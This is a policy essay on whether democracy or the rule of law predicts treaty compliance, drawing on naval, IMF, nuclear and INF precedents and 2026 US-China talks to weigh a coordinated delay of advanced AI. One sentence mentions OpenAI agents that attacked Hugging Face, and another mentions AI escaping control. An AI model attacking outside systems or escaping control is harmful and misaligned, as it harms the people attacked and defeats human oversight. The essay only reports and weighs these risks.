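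- **A changed threat.** For years the United States had not built all the ships it was allowed, so Japan was stronger in practice than on paper. In March 1934 Congress authorised building up to the limits, which would have removed that advantage. This gave Japan a real strategic reason to leave, though Japan had done much to create the hostility by invading Manchuria.
- **Resentment of the ratio.** Many Japanese officers saw 60% as a mark of inferiority. An American law of 1924 that barred Japanese immigrants deepened the sense of insult. In 1934 Japan demanded the same upper limit as Britain and the United States, which both refused.

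Resentment was already strong in 1921, so it cannot by itself explain why Japan left in 1934. The changed threat explains the timing better, but not why Japan rejected the treaties altogether instead of asking for a somewhat better ratio. The loss of civilian control explains the rejection. Japan's party governments accepted unequal limits in 1922 and 1930, but the military had broken their power by the time Japan gave notice of withdrawal.

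This supports the claim that governance matters, with some qualifications. Japan held competitive elections throughout, but its constitution let the armed forces defy the cabinet, so the problem was control of the military more than voting. The treaties also helped to weaken the governments that signed them by giving hardliners a popular grievance. And an elected American Congress passed the immigration law, ignoring the State Department's warnings about its effect on Japan.

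A delay that kept China seven months behind could become a similar grievance. Equal limits, like those in Scher and colleagues' draft, would avoid the insult, but the United States would have to give up more. A third possibility is to compensate the weaker side with something else it values, as the Washington treaty did with its promise about Pacific bases.

### Deciding when a delay ends

Eventually someone has to decide whether to resume development. Finke examined the rules for ending several major agreements, including the Washington treaty, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. The rules mainly cover how an unhappy member can leave. None of the agreements sets out when its goal would count as achieved and the agreement would end.

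An AI agreement needs more than that, because most of its supporters want development to resume once it is safe. Finke looks for rules that track the real danger, that everyone can check, and that leave states enough freedom to make joining acceptable. Each option has a weakness that one side could exploit:

| What would end or relax the delay | Weakness |
|---|---|
| A fixed date | Companies could prepare to race as soon as it passed, and lobby governments not to renew |
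| Approval by an expert council | Governments might weigh the risks differently and resent the loss of control |
| A period without AI incidents | Someone who wanted the delay to continue could cause an incident, and a quiet period under limits says little about safety without them |
| The creation of a joint international AI project | A state whose membership was essential could refuse to join |

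Finke recommends an agreement lasting five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The member states would have to agree to the conditions, and if they failed to, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

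The notice period is meant to let members respond before a country outside the agreement catches up. Even if that country obtained enough chips, it would still have to house them, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Members would need to be free to respond by then. Scher and colleagues' twelve-month notice period would better protect the other members when one of them leaves, but it would slow their response to outsiders. The Washington treaty required two years' notice, which suited battleships because they took years to build.

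Some people will lose whatever the decision. If the delay continues, patients wait longer for treatments and companies keep losing money. If it ends, people who still fear a catastrophe must live with a risk they think unacceptable. Losers who think the process was rigged have reason to evade the decision or fight to reverse it. Tyler's findings suggest that more of them will accept it if they have been heard and the decision-maker has no stake in the result. A council whose members all hold shares in AI companies would have such a stake, and so would one made up entirely of campaigners for a ban.

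Carlsmith suggests making such decisions in stages, with each new level of capability needing its own approval. A mistaken refusal would then be easier to correct, and the losing side could expect another chance to argue its case. He also warns against demanding something close to proof of safety, because waiting has its own dangers. A standard that no system could meet would turn a delay into a permanent ban, and people who had agreed to a temporary measure could fairly say they had never consented to a permanent one.

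The parties must also settle what happens if they cannot agree on whether to extend the delay. Finke's plan requires agreement for an extension, so a state that wants to resume development can refuse. If the delay continued until everyone agreed to end it, a state that benefited from the existing balance could prolong it indefinitely. A leading state might do this to keep its lead, or a trailing state to gain time to catch up in secret. The states would find it easier to choose between these rules at the start, before they know which of them will want to leave.

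## What the treaty record shows

Japan left the naval treaties after its cabinets had lost control of the military, but it also faced a new American building programme, so this case alone cannot show whether Japan would have stayed under a better constitution. Political scientists have therefore compared many states to see whether better-governed ones sign more agreements and keep more of them. Most of these studies measure democracy. A few separate the rule of law or the quality of the civil service from elections, and almost none measure legitimacy.

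### Who signs

The strongest result on signing comes from trade. *Why Democracies Cooperate More* (Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff, 2002) uses 223,568 yearly observations of pairs of countries from 1951 to 1992 to study which pairs formed preferential trade agreements, in which members lower tariffs for one another. Each government is scored on a 21-point scale from highly autocratic to highly democratic. After adjustment for factors such as economic size, distance and alliances, the estimated yearly chance of a new agreement was 0.57% for two full democracies, 0.28% for a democracy and an autocracy, and 0.13% for two autocracies.

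Their explanation is that when times are bad, voters don't know whether to blame bad luck or a leader who raised tariffs to please an industry, so they may remove a leader who did nothing wrong. A trade agreement protects an innocent leader, because other members will complain publicly if the government breaks it. An autocrat with no real election to lose gains less from that protection. Similarly, after an AI accident, voters might not know whether their government had let companies cut corners, and a leader who had been strict could benefit from inspectors who could confirm it.

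The result held when Mansfield and colleagues tried another measure of democracy and added more controls. But both sides usually expect to get richer from a trade agreement, while a delay would require them to give something up. The researchers also counted a country that joined an existing group as forming an agreement with every member, so one enlargement could supply many cases.

Eric Neumayer (2002) found that democracies also sign and ratify more environmental agreements. In *International Law and State Behavior*, however, Simmons (2000) found that democracies were no quicker than other states to accept one of the main legal obligations of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Governments were much more likely to accept it if their neighbours had.

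The record on arms treaties is also mixed. More than 160 states have joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, including nearly every European democracy, but the United States and India stayed out, as did China and Russia. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave because they feared a Russian attack. All five are democracies, and Finland and Estonia have some of the strongest legal systems in the world. They left lawfully, after the six months' notice that the treaty requires, so a count of breaches would miss their exits, but a rival in an AI delay would care about a lawful exit almost as much as a breach.

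### Keeping a promise about money

Simmons studied Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty. A government that accepts it promises to let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and similar bills. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent. A government running out of foreign currency will be tempted to break the promise, and many have. The Dominican Republic was bound by Article VIII from 1967 to 1997 and had restrictions in place every year.

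Her test of compliance is especially useful because it includes democracy, the rule of law and bureaucratic quality as separate measures. It uses 691 yearly observations of countries that had accepted Article VIII, from 1982 to 1995. A firm that advises investors on political risk supplied the rule-of-law scores. They run up to six and reflect strong courts, orderly succession and a habit of settling disputes through established institutions. The results differ sharply:

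- **Rule of law:** moving from 2.3 to 5.7 on the scale lowered the estimated probability of a breach by 45 percentage points.
- **Bureaucratic quality:** a comparable improvement raised it by 38 points.
- **Democracy:** it made no detectable difference.

Simmons explains the first result by reputation. Investors expect a law-abiding government to keep its word, so such a government has more to lose by breaking a promise. As for the second, a government needs competent officials to control who may buy foreign currency, so one without them may comply because it can't enforce such controls. A state with a good civil service is likewise better able to run a secret AI project.

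State capacity seems to help more with treaties that require the state to act, as an agreement to delay AI would. Simmons cites Edith Brown Weiss and Harold Jacobson's (1998) comparison of nine countries under five environmental agreements, which found that trained staff, money and legal authority were crucial to compliance.

This evidence has several weaknesses. Simmons counted every restriction as a breach, although the IMF sometimes approved temporary ones, which made them legal. Investors' opinions of a country's legal system may also partly reflect how it has treated foreign payments. The behaviour of neighbouring countries mattered even more than the rule of law. A comparable rise in breaches across the region raised the probability of a breach by 62 percentage points. Her companion article, *The Legalization of International Monetary Affairs*, also links compliance to the rule of law,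 but it isn't independent confirmation because it examines the same institution.

How a civil service is organised may matter as well as its quality. Carcelli's *Bureaucratic Structure and Compliance with International Agreements* examines a 2001 agreement among rich countries to reduce "tied" aid, which the recipient has to spend on goods from the donor country. Carcelli argues that when several agencies hand out aid, some of them feel little pressure to comply. Aid is very different from superintelligence, but a similar problem could arise in enforcing a delay. A foreign ministry might sign in good faith while the armed forces, the intelligence services and the energy ministry each had an AI project to protect.

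### Which democracies break trade rules

Some evidence suggests that democracies are worse at complying with treaties. Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt (2002), in *Testing International Trade Law*, found that democracies were less likely than other states to comply with rulings under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. But governments settle many trade disputes before a ruling, and those that reach one tend to be the most stubborn, so they may not be a good guide to how democracies treat trade rules in general.

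Rickard's *Democratic Differences* asks why some democracies break GATT and WTO rules more than others. It counts the complaints against each democratic member from 1980 to 2003 for illegally helping particular firms or industries. Rickard expected countries to break the rules more often if they elect legislators by majority or plurality in local districts, as the United States and Britain do. Politicians there can win a close district by protecting one factory, while parties under proportional representation seek votes across the whole country.

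In well-established democracies, the expected number of violations was about four times as high under majoritarian electoral rules as under proportional ones. The chance of a violation in a given year was nearly 7 percentage points higher, and the pattern remained when Rickard left out the United States. Complaints are an imperfect measure of violations, since a country harmed by a breach may decide that a case isn't worth the expense. But complainants win about 90% of decided cases, so most complaints probably reflect a real breach.

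In March 2002, the United States imposed tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. While campaigning in Ohio and West Virginia, President George W. Bush had promised to help the industry, and Rickard presents the tariffs as an attempt to win votes in steel-producing states. Voters there had reason to reward him for breaking an international rule. Audience costs, the support leaders lose at home when they break a commitment, therefore depend on which voters a leader needs.

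The AI companies that would lose most from a delay are also a small group, but the comparison with steel has limits. Many employees of the leading American companies live in California, which has not been competitive in a presidential election for decades. The industry's political strength comes more from campaign money, whose effect Rickard did not test, than from votes.

### How selection distorts the comparison

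States choose which treaties to sign, and this can make a treaty look effective when it has changed nothing. Suppose that 50 of 100 states would mostly avoid some activity even without a treaty, and only 10% of them do it anyway. The other 50 are keen on it, and 80% do it. A treaty then forbids the activity. It changes nobody's behaviour, but 40 of the cautious states sign it and only 10 of the keen ones:

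| | Cautious states | Keen states | States that do the forbidden thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 40, of which 4 do it | 10, of which 8 do it | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| **Don't sign** | 10, of which 1 does it | 40, of which 32 do it | 33 of 50 (66%) |

Anyone who compared the two groups would see a gap of 42 percentage points and might credit the treaty with it.

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) reanalysed Simmons's data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Countries restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations after accepting the IMF's Article VIII, compared with 76% of observations without acceptance. But much of the change came before they signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before acceptance. The IMF encouraged this early change because it usually urged countries to sign only once they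 had removed most of their restrictions.

Simmons had adjusted for economic conditions, but not for factors that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets. To allow for these, von Stein estimated the decisions to sign and to restrict payments together. In the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, the treaty still reduced the probability of new ones by about 13 percentage points. By the second year, the effect was almost zero, compared with about 23 points under the standard method. Selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect that the standard method had attributed to the treaty, depending on how long a country had been free of restrictions.

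In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accepted that selection is a problem but rejected this conclusion. They argue that a treaty can attract states that would mostly comply anyway and still hold them to it later, so evidence of selection does not disprove a constraining effect. They also say that von Stein's method depends on strong statistical assumptions, and that selection explains little of the difference between the two sets of estimates. The size of the treaty's effect remains uncertain, but both sides agree that the raw comparison is unreliable.

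A treaty that only sorts states could still help a rival decide whom to trust. In the example with 100 states, an outsider who knew nothing about a particular state would give it a 55% chance of holding back, just below the 57% trust threshold in the earlier bargain. If the state signed, the outsider's estimate would rise to 76%. This works only if the terms of signing deter governments that plan to cheat. The IMF could ask a country to lift its restrictions first. An AI treaty might similarly require states to open their data centres to chip counts before they receive anything in return. The early stages of Scher and colleagues' plan partly do this.

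Selection can also make one kind of government look more reliable than another. Suppose a democracy and an autocracy would each keep the same six of ten treaties. The democracy's courts would hold it to anything it signed, so it signs only those six and breaks none. The autocracy signs all ten, since nobody at home can hold it to them, and breaks four. The democracy has then kept 100% of the treaties it signed and the autocracy 60%, although both kept the same six. A democracy's good record therefore doesn't show that it would keep a treaty as demanding as an AI delay, because the record covers only treaties it was willing to sign, and it might refuse to sign that one.

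The autocracy in this example resembles what Chyzh calls a "boss" in *Can you trust a dictator* (2014), a personal ruler who governs through a party. Chyzh modelled signing and compliance together and divided autocracies into several types. Bosses were more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to keep them. Other autocracies differed little or not at all from democracies, which broadly fits what Weeks found about threats. Chyzh concludes that earlier studies may have found a democratic advantage because they grouped all autocracies together.

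Governments of every type were also more likely to sign with a boss than with a democracy, and less likely to comply afterwards. A good government may therefore behave worse when its partner is unreliable. As with Weeks's results, the implications for China depend on how much Xi Jinping shares power.

Experiments can avoid selection bias because the researcher decides who considers which treaty. In *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev designed an experiment for 2,000 senior officials in ten democracies and autocracies. Each official considers invented treaties that differ in subject, in enforcement and in how many other democracies and autocracies comply. Schmid and colleagues expect officials in democracies to favour compliance more than officials in autocracies, especially when a treaty concerns social and political reform. They expect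 a smaller gap on technical treaties and on those that most autocracies already follow. These predictions are not findings, but if they proved right, Chinese officials might be more receptive to an AI agreement presented as a technical safety measure than to one presented as a defence of liberal values.

### Breaches that are secret and decisive

Treaties on trade, money and the environment may be poor guides to an AI delay, partly because breaches of them are fairly easy to see. The IMF publishes information on its members' restrictions, and a foreign exporter notices a new tariff at once. Where states can cheat in secret, researchers can count only the breaches that are discovered, so a state that hides its breaches well appears to comply. In 1985, a count of proven violations would have shown the Soviet Union complying with the Biological Weapons Convention, which it was secretly violating.

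The treaty under which rich countries made it a crime to bribe foreign officials raises the same difficulty, because stricter enforcement gives firms a reason both to bribe less and to admit less. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* describes a survey that avoids this problem by asking firms how many activities on a list they have engaged in, but not which ones. Only some firms get a list that includes bribery, so the difference between the two groups' average answers shows how common bribery is without exposing any firm. After monitoring became stricter in 2010, firms from the treaty's member countries reduced their actual bribery compared with competitors from elsewhere. Monitoring can therefore change hidden behaviour, at least among companies, but governments planning a secret AI project would be unlikely to answer such a survey.

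Most breaches in these fields are also reversible. The WTO ruled against the American steel tariffs in November 2003, and Bush lifted them the next month, when the European Union was about to retaliate. American steelmakers had been protected for 21 months, but foreign ones could return to the market. Governments that expect to trade for decades have good reason to protect their reputations. That reason disappears if one breach produces an AI system powerful enough to prevent any later punishment.

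Investors might also push governments to break a delay agreement. Simmons attributes much of the compliance with Article VIII to investors, who penalise a government that blocks foreign payments. An investor with shares in an AI company, however, might profit from a breach, so a government with a strong reputation for protecting property would not face the same pressure to comply.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer comparison, because it requires most of its members to forgo a weapon that could decide a war, and cheats have to work in secret. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove the selection effect by adjusting for each state's general willingness to join treaties. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

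That result concerns the treaty itself, but the list of offenders gives a hint about whether the quality of members' governments matters. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects members' nuclear sites, has found six states in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. None was a liberal democracy when it broke the rules. Romania's breach came out after its communist dictator fell and the new government invited inspectors in.

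Six cases are too few for much confidence, and they are also subject to selection effects. India and Israel were democracies that wanted nuclear weapons, and they never joined the treaty. Many other democracies could rely on American protection and had less need for nuclear weapons of their own. Democracies have also had smaller lapses. In 2000, scientists at a South Korean state institute secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium. South Korea was a democracy by then, and when its government disclosed the experiment in 2004, it said it had not known about it.

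Across these studies, the rule of law has a better record than elections do, though only the IMF research tests the two against each other:

| Study | Field | Part of governance measured | Direction of effect | Relevance to an AI delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield and colleagues | Trade agreements | Democracy | More signing | Low: both sides usually gain by signing |
| Simmons | Foreign payments | Rule of law | Fewer breaches | Medium: a costly promise, but breaches are visible |
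| Simmons | Foreign payments | Bureaucratic quality | More breaches | Medium: a delay also needs capacity to control companies |
| Simmons | Foreign payments | Democracy | None found | Medium: same reason as for rule of law |
| Busch and Reinhardt | Trade rulings | Democracy | Less compliance | Low: covers only disputes that reached a ruling |
| Rickard | Trade rules | Electoral system, among democracies | More breaches under majoritarian rules | Medium: a small group bears the losses |
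| Carcelli | Foreign aid | Division of work between agencies | Less compliance when several agencies share it | Medium: several agencies may run AI projects |
| Chyzh | International treaties | Type of autocracy | Bosses sign more and comply less; others differ little from democracies | High if China's leader rules alone |
| Fuhrmann and Lupu | Nuclear weapons | None; tests the treaty itself | Members less likely to seek weapons | High for secrecy and stakes, but no test of governance |

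## When the two sides are governed differently

Most studies of treaties score one government at a time, but the chances of a coordinated delay depend on the less trusted party. If the United States gave China only a 50% chance of complying, below the 57% threshold in the worked example, American reforms that raised China's confidence in American compliance from 70% to 95% would not save the deal, because the United States would still doubt that China would comply.

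The trust a government needs also depends on how much it fears the rival's victory. The worked example valued a surviving world led by the rival at 0.4, compared with 1 for a world the government led itself. A liberal state might mind less if another liberal state came first, and more if the winner was authoritarian. Changing only that value gives these thresholds:

| Value of a world led by the rival | Trust needed |
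|---|---|
| 0.7 (a liberal rival) | 46% |
| 0.4 (the original example) | 57% |
| 0 (no better than extinction) | 66% |
| −0.5 (worse than extinction) | 73% |

One reason for the fear is that dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler with obedient AI systems might not need them. No court or election could then remove that ruler. Amodei's September essay called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger" to the world, according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

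China's leaders have their own reasons to fear an American victory. They could lose power in a world led by democracies, so they might assign that world almost no value, even if most Chinese people lived well in it. A liberal state cannot remove this fear by becoming more liberal, because its liberalism is one of the causes.

Two democracies can also fail to agree, as Britain and the United States did over cruisers in 1927, though neither seriously expected to fight the other. In Mansfield and colleagues' trade data, mixed pairs did worse than two democracies but better than two autocracies, so in trade a difference in government seems to hinder cooperation without preventing it.

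### Who makes the proposal

In 2025 the political scientist Tobias Risse published a study of whether democracies support arms control more than other states do. He analysed UN General Assembly votes from 1994 to 2016, coding 1,178 resolutions by hand and accounting for their co-sponsors, according to the Peace Research Center Prague. More democratic states gave more support to limits on conventional weapons, whoever proposed them. Democracy made no overall difference on nuclear weapons, but democracies were more favourable to nuclear proposals from other democracies and less favourable to those from non-democracies.

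Risse's explanation is that democratic institutions encourage cooperation on conventional weapons but make states more selective about whom they trust on nuclear ones. Advanced AI is closer to the nuclear case, since one hidden breach could be decisive. Democratic governments might therefore resist a delay that China proposed, even if they would have accepted the same terms from Britain.

The votes are weak evidence of what a government would sign, because General Assembly resolutions are not binding. Alliances could also explain part of the pattern. Many democracies belong to NATO, which relies on American nuclear weapons, and NATO members often oppose the sweeping disarmament resolutions that non-aligned states sponsor. An average across dozens of democracies is a poor guide to the United States, which often votes differently from its allies on disarmament.

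Rivalry by itself may be a smaller obstacle than it seems. Risse (2025), in *Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control*, found that states with a major-power rival were less supportive of arms control only if they were not major powers themselves. When both rivals are major powers, he argues, rivalry gives each more to lose from limiting its own weapons but also more to gain from limiting the other's.

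### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil and Argentina are the usual example of rivals that became democracies and then opened their nuclear sites to each other. In the late 1970s, both were under military rule and working on uranium enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Both also refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair to states without nuclear weapons. No evidence has emerged that either government decided to build a bomb, but each had to consider that the other might.

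Raúl Alfonsín, Argentina's elected president, took office in December 1983, and José Sarney, a civilian, became president of Brazil in March 1985. That November they jointly declared that their nuclear programmes were peaceful. In July 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, an enrichment plant that Argentina had built in secret, and Sarney invited him to a Brazilian plant the following year.

Their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, made the arrangement binding. In July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint inspection agency, known as ABACC. ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. In December 1991 the two countries also accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

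Democracy explains some of this well. The new civilian presidents wanted control over their armed forces, and ending the rivalry removed an argument for secret projects. The press also helped. In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* reported that the Brazilian air force had dug deep shafts at a remote base, apparently for nuclear tests. Collor went there in 1990 to seal one of the shafts in front of the cameras.

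But relations began to improve while both countries were under military rule. In October 1979 Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná river. In May 1980 Brazil's president, General João Figueiredo, visited Buenos Aires, where the two sides signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. In November 1983 Argentina's outgoing military government announced that it could enrich uranium, after first telling Figueiredo privately. So the two countries had started to reassure each other about their most sensitive technology while both were still autocracies.

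Democracy was not enough to produce a binding deal either. Alfonsín and Sarney exchanged visits, but both kept their countries out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Brazil's armed forces continued a secret nuclear programme under Sarney.

The political scientist Etel Solingen offered another explanation in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994). She argued that a government's attitude to nuclear weapons depends on which economic interests support it. Leaders who rely on exporters, foreign investors and international lenders have reason to give up a suspicious nuclear programme, because the programme puts their backers' business at risk. Leaders who rely on protected industries, state companies and the armed forces have less to lose from isolation.

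Her account fits the timing better. Menem and Collor were no more democratic than Alfonsín, but they opened their economies to foreign trade and investment, and they were the ones who accepted inspectors. South Korea and Taiwan also held back from nuclear weapons under authoritarian governments that depended on exports, although American pressure was a large part of the reason. But much else changed around 1990. The Cold War was ending, and civilians in Brazil had gained more control over the armed forces. With only two countries, which changed at nearly the same time, nobody can fully separate these causes.

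Democracy probably made the visits and inspections easier, but it did not start the thaw. Economic interests may better explain why the commitments became binding when they did. If Solingen is right, an AI deal would depend partly on how much China's leaders need foreign markets and technology. American policy is reducing that need. In November 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own chip industry (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Export controls slow China down, which may help the United States bargain, but they also weaken the Chinese companies that would gain most from good relations.

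Brazil and Argentina had an easier problem than the United States and China do. They had not fought each other since the nineteenth century, and neither expected a nuclear lead to settle who would dominate the world.

### The INF Treaty

The closest precedent for a deal between a democracy and a closed state is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and inspectors from each side had watched the other destroy its missiles.

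The Soviet Union was still a one-party state when Gorbachev signed. It did not hold a competitive national election until March 1989, and the Communist Party kept its legal monopoly on power until 1990. A democracy and a one-party state can therefore reach a deep agreement with intrusive inspections.

But Soviet politics had begun to open, and the negotiations changed as it did. Reagan had proposed eliminating these missiles in 1981. Soviet leaders refused, and walked out of the talks in November 1983 when new American missiles arrived in Western Europe. Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and in September 1986 his government accepted foreign inspections of military exercises on Soviet territory, which earlier leaders had rejected as spying.

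At a summit in Reykjavik that October, Gorbachev still insisted on limits to Reagan's missile-defence programme as part of any deal. In December he ended the nearly seven-year internal exile of Andrei Sakharov, the physicist whom Khrushchev had told to leave politics to the politicians. At a forum in Moscow in February 1987, Sakharov argued publicly that the Soviet Union should drop the condition. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped it. Some of Gorbachev's own advisers were urging the same thing, so Sakharov may not have changed the decision. But if Gorbachev already wanted to make the concession, he could now point to a respected scientist who supported it.

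The opening also exposed old breaches. Since 1983, the United States had accused the Soviet Union of building a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Gorbachev let members of the US Congress visit the site in September 1987, and two years later his foreign minister admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

Gorbachev also had other reasons to make a deal. The Soviet economy was in trouble, and the new American missiles could hit Soviet targets within about ten minutes of launch. A more closed Soviet government might have made the same trade for those reasons alone. Brezhnev had signed limits on missiles in 1972 without opening Soviet sites to inspection, and each side checked the other's compliance by satellite. Openness seems to have mattered most for letting inspectors in.

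The Soviet Union behaved well where inspectors could go and cheated where they could not. Biopreparat was still developing biological weapons while American inspectors watched missiles being cut up. The Soviet government also did not tell the Americans that it had supplied some of its allies with missiles of a banned type, a fact that East Germany disclosed in 1990. This record is a better argument for inspection than for relying on a reforming leader.

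The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. According to the American government, Russia later tested and deployed a missile that the treaty banned. By then Russian politics had also become more closed, so the case does not show whether that or the end of inspections mattered more.

### The talks between the United States and China

In 2026 China's government was at least willing to discuss the risks of AI. A 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled, but the US and China planned a new dialogue after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the dialogue remain a modest exchange of technical practices. They wanted it to cover dangers such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and to leave out export controls and access to American models.

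Neither government welcomed Amodei's call in September for a slowdown. On 13 September Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering the next day, Business Standard reported. Asked again about slowing down on 15 September, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. He called for a global framework based on broad consensus, according to People's Daily Online's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). That position would let China avoid a quick bargain with Washington, but it also addresses a real objection, that two countries shouldn't decide for everyone.

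Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two governments to report incidents (text in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

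Such a channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had attacked a Chinese bank instead, the Chinese government might have taken the attack for an American operation. But a government can only pass on what its companies tell it, so the channel depends on each country's rules for reporting incidents.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He made no commitment to slow down. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements a week later still did not explain who would staff the channel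 or what would happen after an alert.

The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this agreement appeared in no written statement. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* compared Bessent's account with the Chinese one, which said that AI should stay under human control but named no limits on military systems. It also recalled that Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands.

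Trump announced the "joint guardrails" the day after the meeting but did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the summit, he had opposed any attempt to "control or stifle" the technology. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

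The two governments have therefore agreed to talk, to warn each other and to respect one principle. In Scher and colleagues' staged plan, secure channels between officials come before any limit on development, so these agreements could be a first step. The same early stages also require chip tracking and advance notice of large training runs, and neither has been announced so far. The US government also continued to treat AI as a race. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

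It is hard to say how much the difference in government explains these modest results. Trump said he wanted to avoid limits to preserve the American lead, and he might want to preserve it against a democratic rival too. Bessent's reasons were closer to a fear of China itself, since he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

The understandings also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029 and Xi has no term limit, so Xi has reason to consider what the next American president will think before he gives up anything of value.

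### A coalition, a bargain or deterrence

There are three main proposals for dealing with a rival that is governed differently, and they make very different assumptions about government.

Amodei set out a strategy called "entente" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, authoritarian rivals would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same offer and giving up the competition.

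The case for an entente rests on the fear of an authoritarian victory. If that would be nearly as bad as extinction, it may be safer to secure a lead before slowing down. The coalition also wouldn't need to trust Beijing at the start. In his 2026 essay, Amodei keeps this order, asking companies in democracies to agree on limits before their governments approach authoritarian ones. But he now says that pacing AI worldwide will require cooperation with China.

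An entente will work only if democracies can agree among themselves, pause and use their lead for safety, and remain democracies once they have overwhelming power. The first condition looks doubtful while the American president rejects what he calls "globalist regulation". The second is difficult because the lead is short. If it is seven months, as Finke estimates, the coalition could pause for at most that long before China caught up, which is far shorter than most proposed delays. The third is in doubt if, as Katzke and Futerman warn, whoever controls superintelligence could overturn their own government.

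China would also have to believe the final offer. It would give up its ability to compete in return for benefits that a much stronger coalition could later take away. The American withdrawal from the Iran deal gives it reason to doubt such a promise. China might prefer to race harder while it still had a chance of catching up, or to attack the coalition's data centres before the lead became permanent.

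Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, attacked the strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so the coalition would be racing towards something that could destroy it along with its rivals. He proposed that the United States and China each stop their own companies from building it, out of self-interest, and then press other countries to do the same. If Tegmark is right about control, it matters much less which kind of government comes first. Amodei's order makes more sense if superintelligence turns out to be fairly easy to control, because the character of the winner would then matter a great deal.

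A second strategy, close to Tegmark's proposal, is for the United States and China to make a deal first and bring in others later. Scher and colleagues' draft and Plan A both take this approach. They assume that each government can control its developers and that inspection can make up for missing trust, but they do not require China to become more liberal. The INF Treaty is the best evidence that this approach can work between an open and a closed government, though it also suggests that the closed one may have to become slightly more open before it lets inspectors in.

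The two countries could reach such a deal faster than a worldwide conference could, and American and Chinese companies have most of the leading models. But other states might resist it. Risse argues that major powers can shape arms-control talks so that most of the burden falls on others. India, for example, has a long rivalry with China and might fear that a joint American and Chinese limit would keep it permanently behind. The deal would also have very little legitimacy in countries that had no say in it.

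A cautious version, such as MacCarthy and Schonander's technical exchange, avoids most of these problems because it requires so little. But it keeps chip exports out of the talks. Access to chips is one of the few things the United States could offer China in return for a delay, so a dialogue that permanently excluded the subject would be hard to turn into a bargain.

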